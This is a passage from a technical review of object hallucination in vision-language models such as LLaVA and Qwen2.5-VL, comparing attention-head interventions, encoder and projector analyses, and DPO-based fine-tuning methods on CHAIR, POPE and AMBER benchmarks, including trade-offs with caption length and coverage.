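| LLaVA-1.5-7B, Nocaps | 43.2 / 14.3 | 35.6 / 9.4 | 35.4 / 11.1 |
| MiniGPT-4, COCO | 40.6 / 13.7 | 35.2 / 11.7 | 32.0 / 11.4 |
| MiniGPT-4, Nocaps | 57.4 / 20.0 | 46.8 / 16.2 | 45.2 / 16.8 |

Both remedies helped in every setting, although LLaVA improved less on the unfamiliar objects. The choice of heads mattered a lot. Fine-tuning 30 random heads in LLaVA left CHAIR-S at 54.4%, and fine-tuning all the weights raised it to 56.3%. It is unclear whether these two controls included the attention penalty, so the penalty may explain part of the difference. Choosing heads only by their influence on hallucinated words, without subtracting their influence on real ones, also worked less well. Switching off text attention in those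 heads lowered CHAIR-S only to 41.8%.

The benefit was smaller in larger models. Switching off text attention reduced CHAIR-S by 43% in LLaVA-1.5-7B, by 20% in LLaVA-1.5-13B (from 48.6% to 38.8%) and by 12% in LLaVA-1.6-34B (from 23.2% to 20.4%). The number of heads with a contrastive score above a quarter of the model's maximum also fell, from 42 to 37 to 10. The 34B model has a different backbone and processes images at higher resolution, so size may not be the cause. Still, hallucination heads may be less important in current large models than in LLaVA-1.5-7B.

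Chameleon-30B's developers trained it on images and text together from the start, so it has no text-only predecessor. The remedy lowered its CHAIR-I only from 12.6% to 12.5%. We would expect this if the remedy mainly corrects tendencies inherited from a text-only model, but the evidence is weak because it comes from a single model that differs in many other ways.

### Fewer errors or shorter captions?

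A model that mentions fewer objects will usually hallucinate less, and Yang and colleagues did not report how many real objects the captions left out after each remedy. They had three students rate 500 captions from each version on a scale of 1 to 5. The rating for avoiding hallucination rose from 3.25 to 3.87 with text attention switched off and to 3.78 after fine-tuning. Ratings for fluency and descriptiveness barely changed, from 3.99 to 3.85 with text attention off and 4.01 after fine-tuning, so the remedies are unlikely to have reduced hallucination just by making the captions very brief.

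Sandhu, Senapati and Kammachi (2026), in *Targeting the Attention Heads Behind Object Hallucination in LLaVA*, measured this trade-off in a related experiment. They ranked LLaVA-1.5-7B's heads by how much their attention to the image dropped around hallucinated words, then used ablation to narrow the list to 32. They trained a LoRA adapter that could change only those heads, using a loss similar to DPO's that favored human COCO captions over hallucinated captions written by LLaVA.

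They also added a check that runs while the model writes. If the 32 heads together give less than 8% of their attention to the image, the check lowers the scores of all object words by ten times the shortfall. At 5%, for example, the scores fall by 0.3, which multiplies an object word's odds relative to a non-object word by about 0.74.

On 400 new images, the combined method reduced CHAIR-S from 37.0% to 23.0% and CHAIR-I from 15.6% to 9.6%. But the average caption shrank from 61 words to 30, and the share of real objects that the captions mentioned fell from 78% to 70%. Human COCO captions are short, so the preference pairs trained the model to be brief as well as accurate.

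Sandhu and colleagues then repeated the test with different limits on the number of new tokens.

| Version | Token limit | Average words | CHAIR-S | CHAIR-I |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 64 | 49.5 | 28.0 | 10.7 |
| Original | 128 | 84.2 | 51.2 | 17.9 |
| Adapter and check | 64 | 27.9 | 21.5 | 9.1 |
| Adapter and check | 128 | 43.7 | 21.5 | 9.2 |

At a limit of 128 tokens, the method cut CHAIR-S by 58%, but the original model wrote nearly twice as many words as the adapted one. Their outputs are closest in length when the original is limited to 64 tokens and the adapted model to 128, and there CHAIR-S differs by only 6.5 points and CHAIR-I by 1.5. Some of the improvement therefore seems real, but most of the gain at 128 tokens comes from shorter outputs.

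Their control for the choice of heads probably exaggerates how much better the selected heads are. On a separate set of 200 images, an adapter on 32 random heads, matched by layer, left CHAIR-S at 40.0%, the same as the original model, while the adapter on the selected heads reduced it to 10.0%. On the main set of 400 images, however, the adapter alone had reduced CHAIR-S only to 26.5%. Sampling is unlikely to explain the difference between 10.0% and 26.5%.

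### Different questions depend on different heads

Captioning and yes-or-no questions seem to involve different hallucination heads. In *Intervene-All-Paths*, Qian, Zheng and colleagues (2025) scored the heads of LLaVA-1.5-7B by how much each raised the probability of correct answers compared with incorrect ones. Head rankings from two versions of POPE had a correlation of 0.82. When the researchers turned POPE's yes-or-no questions into multiple choice but kept the same images, the correlation with the original ranking was only 0.12.

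One reason is that image information reaches the answer by different routes. Qian and colleagues blocked all attention from the answer's words to the image. POPE accuracy fell by less than 2 points, because the question's tokens already contained the necessary image information. In captions, where the model must attend to the image again for each new object, CHAIR-I rose from 14.6% to 32.4%.

This helps to explain why switching off text attention in hallucination heads barely changed POPE scores when Qian and colleagues tested it. Accuracy on the hardest questions was 80.9% with or without it, although CHAIR-S fell from 52.2% to 33.2%. Their own method chose heads separately for each type of question, switched off those that favoured wrong answers, and doubled the output of those that favoured right answers or attended to the relevant part of the image. It lowered CHAIR-S to 26.6% and raised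 accuracy on the hardest POPE questions to 82.8%.

Studies also disagree about side effects. Yang and colleagues found that switching off text attention raised LLaVA's score on MM-Vet, a broad test of visual skills, from 31.4 to 34.3. When Sun and colleagues tested the same method, the score fell from 27.6 to 23.5. The two baselines differ by nearly 4 points, so differences in how the teams ran the test may explain much of the disagreement. The improvement in general ability is therefore much less certain than the fall in CHAIR, which all three teams observed.

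Visual retrieval heads appear to serve a wider range of tasks. Park and colleagues identified them using only requests to draw a box around an object, but switching them off also impaired answers about colours, sizes, counts and diagrams. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, switching them off cut accuracy on questions about attributes from 63.8% to 40.5%, while switching off random heads left it at 63.7%. One model correctly answered yes when asked whether a picture contained any purple jets, but answered no once its retrieval heads were switched off.

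Park and colleagues used these failures as training data for DPO. For each of 6,000 requests, the preferred answer came from the intact model and the rejected one from the same model with its 20 retrieval heads switched off. This trains the model to avoid the answers it gives when it can't find the evidence. Accuracy at locating objects rose by an average of 0.78 percentage points across three datasets, a larger gain than with rejected answers generated by switching off random heads.

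The gain is small, and Park and colleagues did not measure hallucination. The purple-jet example is also an error of omission, so training against such failures could make a model better at finding objects without making it less likely to invent them. Other preference methods are designed to guide attention more directly to the right evidence.

### Is attention to the image a sign of grounding?

*Same Attention, Different Truths* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared real and hallucinated objects in LLaVA-1.5-7B's descriptions of 500 COCO images. For object words, attention to the image was strongest in layers 20 to 27, and in those layers it was about the same for real and hallucinated objects. This is evidence against the idea that models hallucinate because they pay too little attention to the image.

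The image positions that received the most attention differed in content. When the model correctly wrote "suitcase", the logit lens often decoded those positions to word fragments such as "suit" or "lug". When the model hallucinated a mobile phone, those positions covered a blurry patch of ground and did not decode to "phone".

This is a serious objection to any method that treats high visual attention as proof of grounding. It doesn't contradict the evidence about hallucination heads, because an average over many heads can hide a change in a few. Layers 20 to 27 contain 256 heads. If image attention in ten of them dropped from 30% to 10% before a hallucinated word, the overall average would fall by only 0.8 percentage points. Yang and colleagues also identified their heads by switching them off, so their evidence doesn't depend on a difference in total attention.

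Other results suggest that the location of attention matters more than the total amount. According to Sandhu and colleagues, *Devils in Middle Layers of Large Vision-Language Models* (2024) found that real objects receive more visual attention than hallucinated ones, which conflicts with Wang and colleagues' result. *Contrast Where It Matters* (2026) measured how much attention went to the region relevant to a question, adjusted for the region's size. This measure was similar for correct and incorrect answers in early layers but differed in the middle layers. Kim and colleagues found no significant correlation between a head's importance and its total attention to the image, but across image positions, attention and importance had a correlation of 0.70 in LLaVA-1.5-7B. Attention maps therefore give a rough idea of which patches matter but are poor at identifying important heads.

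Experiments that change attention directly have produced conflicting results. Yang and colleagues multiplied the image attention of hallucination heads by up to 3.5 and saw no reduction in hallucination, but reducing text attention in the same heads worked. Multiplying image attention by 3.5 would lower the average ratio of text to image attention from 4.75 to about 1.36, almost the same as in non-hallucination heads. Restoring a normal balance was therefore not enough, because the text these heads attended to still contributed to the output.

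Yang and colleagues offer a geometric explanation in which image vectors cannot reproduce some directions in the space of text vectors. Their calculation doesn't establish this, because it measures how much of the text vectors image vectors can reproduce (the size of their projection onto the image space) rather than how much is left over.

However, Qian and colleagues found that PAI, an existing method that strengthens attention to the image, reduced CHAIR-S from 52.2% to 28.8%. Sun and colleagues multiplied text attention by 0.1 and image attention by 3.5 in 20 heads that gave too much attention to text. This accounted for most of a fall in CHAIR-S from 51.8% to 28.8%, but because they made both changes together, it isn't clear which one mattered. Yang and colleagues' negative result therefore applies to raising image attention in a small group of heads, and doesn't mean that raising it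 never helps.

### Encoder, projector or backbone?

All of these head experiments changed the language backbone, but a hallucination could begin earlier. The vision encoder might fail to distinguish a bench from a wall, or the projector might lose the distinction.

Oh and Hwang (2025), in *Vision-Encoders (Already) Know What They See*, tested the encoder on its own. They were responding to Liu, Ji and colleagues, who had built the OHD-Caps dataset in 2024 and attributed hallucination to the encoder's limited capacity. In each OHD-Caps question, a CLIP model must pick the accurate caption for an image from a set that includes captions with hallucinated objects. CLIP normally does this by comparing the image with each whole sentence, which gave the right answer only 12% to 23% of the time.

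Oh and Hwang kept the same CLIP model and changed the score. They extracted the nouns $n_1,\dots,n_N$ from each caption $s$ and averaged their individual scores with that of the full sentence:

$$\text{F-CLIPScore}(s)=\frac{\text{CLIPScore}(s)+\sum_{i=1}^{N}\text{CLIPScore}(n_i)}{N+1}.$$

Suppose a photograph shows a dog on a couch and no frisbee. CLIP might score "a dog on a couch with a frisbee" at 0.30 and "a dog on a couch" at 0.29, ranking the wrong caption first. If the separate scores are 0.26 for "dog", 0.24 for "couch" and 0.14 for "frisbee", averaging each caption's score with those of the objects it mentions gives 0.235 for the caption with the frisbee and 0.263 for the accurate one, which now ranks first.

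With this score, accuracy rose from 22.6% to 62.2% on COCO images and from 12.4% to 46.6% on Nocaps images, so the encoder's output contained information about missing objects that the usual score missed. Oh and Hwang conclude that the encoder is probably not the main cause of hallucination. But 62% accuracy still leaves many errors, and training CLIP on the task raised accuracy to at least 84%. The test also relies on CLIP's own text encoder and its summary of the whole image, whereas LLaVA's backbone receives separate patch vectors through a projector, so LLaVA may not be able to use the same information.

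To test the projector, Oh and Hwang joined CLIP to Llama 2 7B, kept both frozen, and used their score to filter the captions for projector training. Removing the lowest-scoring 30% raised POPE accuracy from 50.6% to 55.5%. They argue that improving only the projector's training data can reduce hallucination. The evidence is weak, because guessing gives 50%, and removing 20%, 40%, 50% or 60% of the data produced accuracies between 50.1% and 51.8%. The model had also not been instruction-tuned, so it may have scored poorly because it had not learned to answer questions.

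Yang and colleagues did the reverse, fine-tuning only attention heads and the output layer in the backbone. This reduced CHAIR-S by about a third while the encoder and projector stayed the same. Both studies found that a model can hallucinate less without a better encoder, but Oh and Hwang recommend changing the projector's training data, while Yang and colleagues recommend changing attention inside the language model. The evidence for intervening in the backbone is much stronger because it includes larger effects, two models and a comparison with random heads.

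A successful repair doesn't prove that the fault began in the repaired component. Suppose a model writes "bowl" whenever the word's score exceeds 3. A blurry round patch contributes 2, and the preceding words about a dining table contribute 2 more. Halving either contribution lowers the score to 3, so the model no longer writes "bowl". The error required both contributions, but a researcher who cleaned up the patch would blame vision, and one who suppressed the text would blame the language prior.

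Wang and colleagues masked the image regions that received the most attention before a hallucinated word, then had the model write the caption again. If the word disappeared, they attributed it to visual uncertainty. If it remained, as when the model kept adding a microwave to a kitchen, they attributed it to contextual priors. They attributed about twice as many hallucinated words to visual uncertainty as to contextual priors, which seems to conflict with an account based on heads that read text. But a word that disappears when its region is masked may still have depended on the language prior.

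The ratio may also be too high because covering any part of an image can change the caption. *Contrast Where It Matters* included a control in a similar test, which asked whether an object was present. Masking a different, real object that had drawn attention corrected 23.5% of hallucinations, while masking a control region corrected 2.2%. Misleading image regions therefore cause some hallucinations, but perhaps a smaller share than Wang and colleagues found in captions.

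A better way to locate the fault would be to follow the same hallucinated objects through the whole model. Researchers could train probes to detect whether a bench is present from the encoder's output, the projector's output and each layer of the backbone. If the encoder's output already fails to show that the bench is absent, changing the backbone can at most make the model more cautious. If the information disappears after the projector, better projector training should help. If the information reaches the middle layers but the model writes "bench" anyway, the problem lies in how the backbone uses that information. Qwen2.5-VL showed this pattern on the frozen-lake questions it answered wrongly, since its middle layers were still informative. Retraining hallucination heads should help most with this last kind of error, but nobody appears to have tested this.

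## Benchmark trials: what tuning does to hallucination rates

Most attempts to reduce hallucination change the training examples or the loss and let training determine which weights to adjust, rather than selecting particular attention heads. The reported gains can be large. One method from 2026 cut the share of LLaVA-1.5-7B's descriptions that contain a hallucinated object from 52.7% to 4.0%. It is harder to tell whether such a model uses the image better or has mostly stopped mentioning the objects it used to get wrong.

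### How instruction tuning can teach hallucination

Instruction tuning can make a model expect objects that often appear together in its training answers. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *HII-DPO*, separate this expectation from the visual evidence. Let $z=1$ if the model asserts that an object is present and $z=0$ if it doesn't. Bayes' rule gives

$$\log\frac{p(z=1\mid I,x)}{p(z=0\mid I,x)}=\underbrace{\log\frac{p(I\mid z=1,x)}{p(I\mid z=0,x)}}_{\text{visual evidence}}+\underbrace{\log\frac{p(z=1\mid x)}{p(z=0\mid x)}}_{\text{language prior}}.$$

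Suppose that in a kitchen, the text alone makes a sink 20 times as likely as no sink, but the photograph favours "no sink" by 5 to 1. The combined odds are still 4 to 1 in favour of a sink, so the model mentions one 80% of the time.

Even accurate training descriptions can give a model a prior strong enough to outweigh weak visual evidence. Inaccurate descriptions add to the problem. GPT-4 wrote LLaVA's training answers without seeing the images, so it may have invented some details.

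Yes-or-no questions have a similar weakness. Sarkar, Ebrahimi and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Object Hallucination in MLLMs via Data-Augmented Phrase-Level Alignment*, describe LLaVA-1.5-13B confirming that there was a tie in a picture of a wedding cake. They suggest this happened because ties and wedding cakes often occur together and because the answer to most training questions is "yes".

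An early remedy was to add negative instructions, which ask about absent objects and have "no" as the target answer. According to Sarkar and colleagues, such methods need more than 500,000 examples and don't suit models that have already finished training. LRV-Instruction, a 2023 model that used this approach, scored 528.4 on the hallucination questions in the MME benchmark, compared with 648.3 for LLaVA-1.5-7B. The models differ in too many other ways for this comparison to show whether negative instructions helped.

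Later work suggests that training on contrasting answers can improve a model without new images. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models by Self-Injecting Hallucinations*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reused 23,000 images and prompts from LLaVA's instruction tuning but discarded the original answers. They used LLaVA-1.5-7B's own description of each image as the preferred answer. To make the rejected answer, they replaced about a fifth of that description's sentences with ones the model had written without seeing the image, each about an absent object that often appears alongside those described. Training with DPO on these pairs lowered CHAIR-S from 51.0% to 38.1%, although the preferred answers could contain errors.

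### How DPO can lower its loss without using the image

For any answer $y$, the log-probability splits into a text term and an image term:

$$\log p(y\mid I,x)=\underbrace{\log p(y\mid x)}_{t(y)}+\underbrace{\log\frac{p(y\mid I,x)}{p(y\mid x)}}_{v(y,I)}.$$

Here $p(y\mid x)$ is the probability the model gives the answer when it has only the question. If $\delta$ stands for the change from the reference model, the gap inside the DPO loss becomes

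$$\Delta=\big[\delta t(y_w)-\delta t(y_l)\big]+\big[\delta v(y_w,I)-\delta v(y_l,I)\big].$$

The loss depends only on the sum, so training can widen the gap through the first bracket alone.

Suppose a photograph shows a kitchen without a sink. The preferred answer is "The kitchen has no sink" and the rejected one is "The kitchen has a sink". The table shows two ways to reach the same loss with $\beta=0.1$. Each sum adds the text term to the image term.

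| Version | "No sink" | "A sink" | Gap $\Delta$ | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | −4 + 1 = −3 | −3 + 0.5 = −2.5 | 0 | 0.693 |
| Only the text term changes | −2 + 1 = −1 | −6 + 0.5 = −5.5 | 5 | 0.474 |
| Only the image term changes | −4 + 3 = −1 | −3 − 2.5 = −5.5 | 5 | 0.474 |

Suppose the model sees another kitchen that does have a sink, and the image adds −1 to "no sink" and +1 to "a sink". The original model scores "no sink" at −5 and "a sink" at −2, so it correctly answers "a sink". The version with the changed text term scores them at −3 and −5, so it wrongly answers "no sink". On the training photograph, this version is indistinguishable from a model that learned to use the image.

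This shortcut works only if the preferred answers have something in common, such as brevity or a tendency to leave out sinks. If the preferred answer were "a sink" in half the training pairs and "no sink" in the other half, a shift in the text term would help on one half and hurt on the other. The risk of image-blind learning therefore depends on the data. Training on ordinary text pairs can also change how a model processes images, as shown by the matched comparison of DPO and supervised tuning described earlier, in which DPO improved the image encoder.

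### Contrasting images instead of answers

One way to close the shortcut is to keep the answer fixed and change the image. Xing, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *RE-ALIGN*, add a second loss to DPO:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{image}}=-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid I,x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid I,x)}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid I',x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid I',x)}\right]\right),$$

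where $I'$ is a similar image retrieved from the training set. Because both terms contain the same answer, $\delta t(y_w)$ cancels and only the image terms remain. The earlier method mDPO used the same idea with a randomly cropped copy of the original image.

Xing and colleagues also use the retrieved image to create the rejected answer. They mask the words for objects, attributes and relations in a good answer, then have the model fill the gaps using the retrieved image instead of the correct one, which makes the mistakes plausible.

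The benefit of the extra loss was small. On the random, popular and adversarial versions of POPE, LLaVA-1.5-7B scored 88.14, 87.23 and 85.10 before training. Plain DPO on the same data gave 88.18, 87.30 and 85.23, and the combined loss gave 88.65, 87.43 and 85.16. POPE's answers come from dataset annotations, so a few mislabelled images could account for differences this small. The paper also gives identical scores on all five tests for three different weights of the image loss, which may be a copying error.

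Contrasting images can penalize accurate parts of an answer. Suppose the answer mentions a stove and a sink, and the rejected image lacks only the sink. The loss lowers the probability of the whole answer for that image, including the accurate part about the stove. Yang and colleagues argue that this makes models terse and erodes knowledge they learned during supervised tuning.

HII-DPO, the researchers' own method, changes the image but keeps the contrast between answers. An object detector finds an object in a photograph, and the researchers mask that object repeatedly until the detector no longer finds it. They keep the masked image if the model still mentions the object in at least five of ten descriptions. The preferred and rejected answers share an opening and differ in one sentence, which mentions an absent object only in the rejected answer. The researchers pair both answers with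 the masked image, where the scene still suggests the missing object.

Training on images selected because they fool the particular model reduced hallucinations more than training on randomly masked objects. On a test of about 800 masked images, LLaVA-1.5-7B mentioned the hidden object in 68.6% of its descriptions before this training, 37.2% after training on randomly masked objects, and 18.8% after training on the selected images.

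This test can't distinguish better use of the image from a weaker prior, because the correct response is always to leave the object out. A model that never mentioned sinks would pass every sink question. Masking also hides an object without showing that it is absent, so a person might reasonably guess what is behind the mask. To rule out a weaker prior, researchers would also have to show the model the unmasked photographs and check that it still mentions the objects.

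The results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B suggest that some of these errors arise while the model writes its descriptions. It answered yes to only 3.6% of direct questions about the hidden objects but mentioned them in 47.0% of its descriptions. The 47.0% figure is inflated because the researchers selected images that made several models, including some from the Qwen family, hallucinate in descriptions. That selection did not directly affect the 3.6% figure.

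### Perceptual errors and attention

In *P²-DPO*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) try to correct cases where the model attends to the right place but still answers wrongly. They generate two types of preference pairs from the model's own answers. For the first, they crop the region that received the most attention. The model writes the preferred answer with this crop added to the original image and the rejected answer with the region partly erased. For the second, the rejected answer comes from a noisy copy of the image. An extra loss rewards the model for assigning the preferred answer a higher probability when the crop is available than when the region is erased.

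They also measured how attention changed, using questions about text in images where the answer's location is known. The attention focus ratio is the average attention inside the box marking the answer divided by the average outside it. A separate score, processing accuracy, covers only questions where this ratio is above 14.

| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Attention focus ratio | Processing accuracy |
|---|---|---|
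| Before training | 14.73 | 66.29% |
| Plain DPO | 15.57 | 65.71% |
| P²-DPO | 18.71 | 70.10% |

Plain DPO focused the model's attention slightly more but didn't improve its answers. P²-DPO improved both focus and answers, which is better evidence of a change in visual processing than a lower CHAIR score would be. Even so, after P²-DPO the model got nearly 30% of questions wrong when its attention was well focused. If Zhang and colleagues applied the threshold separately to each model, the accuracies also cover different sets of questions, since more questions would pass the threshold after P²-DPO.

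Both types of pair seem necessary. The full method lowered the hallucination rate on AMBER, the share of descriptions with at least one hallucination, from 36.4% to 26.7% in the main comparison and to 29.3% in the ablation study. The rate was 34.7% without the cropped pairs and 33.6% without the noisy pairs, about the same as with plain DPO.

Yao, Fu and colleagues (2026) found in *ADAPT* that average attention to the image fell by more than 40% as answers got longer, while hallucinated words became more common. The two trends could have separate causes. The earlier finding that real and hallucinated objects receive similar attention in LLaVA's later layers is a reason for caution about linking them.

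ADAPT builds a map of relevant regions from the model's attention as it generates its first five tokens, then corrects the map for positions that attract attention even when the image is pure noise. It uses the map to highlight the image before the model answers, to redirect attention when it drifts, and to train the model with a modified DPO loss. That loss pairs the preferred answer with the highlighted image and the rejected answer with noise.

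Changing the images in this way does not remove the text shortcut, because the two answers still differ and $\delta t(y_w)-\delta t(y_l)$ stays in the gap, as in plain DPO. Most of ADAPT's improvement on LLaVA-1.5-7B came from highlighting and redirecting attention, which don't train the model. These steps lowered the model's hallucination rate on AMBER from 36.4% to 16.7%, and adding training lowered it only to 15.2%. Training made more difference in Qwen2.5-VL-3B, where the rate fell from 44.4% to 23.7% without training and to 13.5% with it.

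### Penalising the sentence that goes wrong

A long rejected description may contain one invented object and ten real ones. Standard DPO lowers the probability of the whole text relative to the preferred answer, so the training signal against that one error is noisy.

Sarkar and colleagues penalise only the wrong phrases. They alter an accurate description, for instance by changing "white shirt" to "black dress", and compare the probabilities of each correct phrase $c_i$ and its hallucinated replacement $h_i$:

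$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{phrase}}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}-\log\frac{p(c_i)}{p(c_i)+p(h_i)}.$$

DPA fine-tunes a model to favour a correct phrase over a wrong one. If the correct phrase has probability 0.2 and the wrong one 0.3, the loss is 0.92. Lowering the wrong phrase's probability to 0.05 reduces the loss to 0.22. A second term penalises changes in the model's predictions on ordinary answers. DPA lowered the CHAIR-S hallucination rate from 50.0% to 41.4% in LLaVA-1.5-7B, but only from 47.2% to 45.4% in the 13B version.

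Peng, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Object Hallucinations via Sentence-Level Early Intervention*, work with whole sentences and try to prevent the first hallucination in a description. They found that removing hallucinated objects from the second sentence also made hallucinations less likely in later sentences. Their method, SENTINEL, has the model write several candidates for the next sentence and checks the objects in each with two detectors. A sentence whose objects both detectors find becomes the preferred answer, and one with an object that neither finds becomes the rejected answer. SENTINEL then adds an accurate sentence to the description and repeats the process.

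The text preceding each pair had a large effect on hallucination. LLaVA-1.5-7B hallucinated in 4.3% of its descriptions when all the preceding sentences in the training data were accurate, 8.6% when they were the model's ordinary output and 14.3% when they contained hallucinations. Yang and colleagues also found that pairs of single sentences worked better than pairs of complete answers. With their masked images, the hallucination rate was 4.0% for sentence pairs and 12.5% for complete answers.

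Peng and colleagues kept the wording close to the model's own, but this mattered less. When GPT-4 rewrote the same pairs, the hallucination rate rose only from 4.3% to 4.8%.

### Giving hard pairs more influence

Qiu, Ning and colleagues (2026) argue in *DA-DPO* that plain DPO trains too much on pairs that are already easy to tell apart. They estimate each pair's difficulty from CLIP and LLaVA scores for its two answers. They then multiply the DPO gap by a factor $\hat\beta$, which ranges from 1 for the hardest pairs to 2 for the easiest.

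The larger factor $\hat\beta$ for easy pairs initially gives them more influence. With the paper's setting of $\beta=0.2$, the weight of a pair in the gradient is $0.2\hat\beta\,\sigma(-0.2\hat\beta\Delta)$. When the gap $\Delta$ is 0, this weight is 0.1 for the hardest pair and 0.2 for the easiest. When the gap reaches 10, the weights are 0.024 and 0.007, respectively. DA-DPO therefore reduces the influence of easy pairs only after the model has learned to separate their preferred and rejected responses.

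The evidence that hard pairs are more useful is mixed. Qiu and colleagues divided the training data into quarters by difficulty and trained a separate model on each. When CLIP estimated the difficulty, CHAIR-S was 41.3% after training on the hardest quarter and 52.7% after training on the easiest. When LLaVA estimated it, the four results ranged from 42.3% to 48.3% with no clear trend. They suspect that some of the hardest pairs are mislabelled, with a rejected answer that is correct.

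### The data matter more than the loss

For each new method, the table gives scores for the base model, plain DPO and the method itself. Both columns show the share of descriptions with at least one hallucination. The table leaves out DPA because Sarkar and colleagues' CHAIR results don't include a score for plain DPO.

| Method | Source of scores | LLaVA-1.5 | Object HalBench (%) | AMBER (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
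| HII-DPO | Yang and colleagues | 13B | 46.0 / 6.7 / 2.9 | 31.9 / 15.5 / 11.4 |
| Re-Align | Yang and colleagues | 13B | 46.0 / 6.7 / 38.4 | 31.9 / 15.5 / 31.8 |
| SENTINEL | Peng and colleagues | 13B | 46.0 / 6.7 / 3.3 | 31.9 / 15.5 / 11.7 |
| P²-DPO | Zhang and colleagues | 7B | not reported | 36.4 / 34.5 / 26.7 |
| ADAPT, training only | Yao and colleagues | 7B | not reported | 36.4 / 34.5 / 25.0 |
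| ADAPT, all steps | Yao and colleagues | 7B | 54.4 / 49.0 / 30.7 | 36.4 / 34.5 / 15.2 |
| DA-DPO | Qiu and colleagues | 7B | 54.7 / 43.3 / 39.7 | 36.4 / 35.7 / 28.0 |

Plain DPO's results vary more than those of any other method in the table. It lowers the first score from 46.0% to 6.7% in one set of trials and from 54.7% to 43.3% in another. The models differ in size, but the preference data probably explain much more of the difference. When Qiu and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5-7B with plain DPO on three datasets, the rate was 43.3% with the first and 49.0% with the second. With the third, the only one labelled by people, it was 58.3%, which is worse than with no training.

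HII-DPO and SENTINEL, which have the lowest hallucination rates, use essentially the standard DPO loss but change the images, the sentences and the preceding text. They also rely on text contrasts, which a model could learn from without using the image. That possibility evidently doesn't prevent a large fall in hallucination rates. It may even contribute to the fall, because a model that becomes less likely to mention commonly hallucinated objects will have a lower rate.

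DA-DPO has the cleanest comparison because it uses the same data as its plain DPO baseline. Its advantage of 3.6 points on Object HalBench and 7.7 on AMBER is therefore good evidence for the new loss. The comparison for ADAPT is weaker because the data may differ as well as the method. Its plain DPO scores for the 7B model match those that Qiu and colleagues report for a dataset ADAPT did not use.

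Scores from different papers are often not comparable, even for the same untuned model. Yang and colleagues report an Object HalBench rate of 15.0% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, while Yao and colleagues report 32.3%. Most of these trials use LLaVA-1.5, which hallucinates a lot. P²-DPO lowered the hallucination rate on AMBER by nearly 10 points in that model but by only 0.9 points in Qwen2.5-VL-3B and 4.1 in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, so the results may not carry over to larger current models.

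### What the gains cost

AMBER's coverage score is the share of an image's annotated objects that the description mentions. It helps show whether a model has simply become more cautious. In Qiu and colleagues' trials, DPO's effect on coverage depended on the starting model. LLaVA-OneVision-7B is a newer model whose descriptions cover more of the image.

| Model | Version | Coverage | Hallucinated share of objects | Descriptions with a hallucination |
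|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Base | 51.0% | 7.8% | 36.4% |
| | Plain DPO | 58.4% | 5.5% | 35.7% |
| | DA-DPO | 57.4% | 4.3% | 28.0% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | Base | 52.4% | 7.1% | 33.9% |
| | Plain DPO | 61.9% | 6.6% | 45.7% |
| | DA-DPO | 59.0% | 5.1% | 32.2% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | Base | 74.8% | 8.4% | 70.4% |
| | Plain DPO | 66.5% | 7.7% | 59.0% |
| | DA-DPO | 64.1% | 7.0% | 51.8% |

Plain DPO made the 13B model mention more real objects and a slightly smaller share of false ones, yet more of its descriptions contained at least one error. Judged only by the last column, the model would seem less accurate after training. In LLaVA-OneVision, by contrast, both methods reduced errors partly by making the model mention fewer objects. DA-DPO lowered the share of hallucinated objects by about a sixth and coverage by about a seventh.

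The main results for HII-DPO and SENTINEL do not include coverage, so it is unclear how much of their much larger improvement comes from more cautious descriptions. In one published example, HII-DPO removed an invented bench and person from the description of a tree, but the new description was also much shorter.

Length explains only part of the differences between methods. In Sarkar and colleagues' comparison on LLaVA-1.5-7B, DPA made descriptions 8% shorter and lowered CHAIR-S to 41.4%. HA-DPO, an earlier preference method, made them 10% shorter and lowered it to 38.2%. EOS, a 2024 method named after the end-of-sequence token, made them 21% shorter but lowered it only to 40.2%. Another model, VILA-1.5-13B, wrote descriptions 82% longer than untuned LLaVA-1.5-13B did but had a lower CHAIR-S (33.0% against 47.2%). DPA then lowered VILA's rate to 30.0% with almost no change in length.

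Training can also damage unrelated abilities. Plain DPO lowered LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy on GQA, a test of visual reasoning, from 62.0% to 45.3%, while accuracy with DA-DPO was 59.8%. SENTINEL barely changed accuracy on the general question set VQAv2, from 78.5% to 78.4%. In Yang and colleagues' tests, adding pairs of masked and unmasked images to SENTINEL's data lowered the hallucination rate on Object HalBench from 5.5% to 1.5%, but VQAv2 accuracy fell to 77.0%.

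Some of the reported damage may come from how the tests were run. Yang and colleagues found that Re-Align reduced LLaVA's score on TextVQA, which asks about text in images, from 58.2 to 48.0. Xing and colleagues reported 58.55 for the same method. Their mDPO scores differ by a similar amount (47.3 and 57.90), so the lower scores are more likely to reflect a difference in how the two teams ran the test than real damage to both models.

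Automated labeling can also introduce errors into the training data. HII-DPO relies on a detector to decide which objects are present, and the hallucination rate was 4.0% at the best confidence threshold, 7.2% at a lower one and 9.3% at a higher one. HII-DPO's masking step covers the same 80 object types that CHAIR counts, so the benchmark may overstate the improvement on other objects.

### When reinforcement learning raises hallucination

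Reinforcement learning that trains models to reason at length can instead increase hallucination. *More Thinking, Less Seeing?* (2025) compared eight multimodal reasoning models with the Qwen2.5-VL models they were built from, at 3 and 7 billion parameters. On five benchmarks that test perception and hallucination, including MMHal-Bench, the reasoning models did worse than their starting models at both sizes.

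The paper attributes the difference to the "reasoning paradigm itself". The comparison shows that the complete training recipes raised hallucination, but it doesn't separate the effect of reinforcement learning from the effects of the training data or the longer answers. Longer answers are a plausible cause, because Peng et al. and Yao et al. found more hallucinations later in a text. A reasoning model writes a long text before it reaches its answer, and an early misreading of the image becomes part of the context for every later step.

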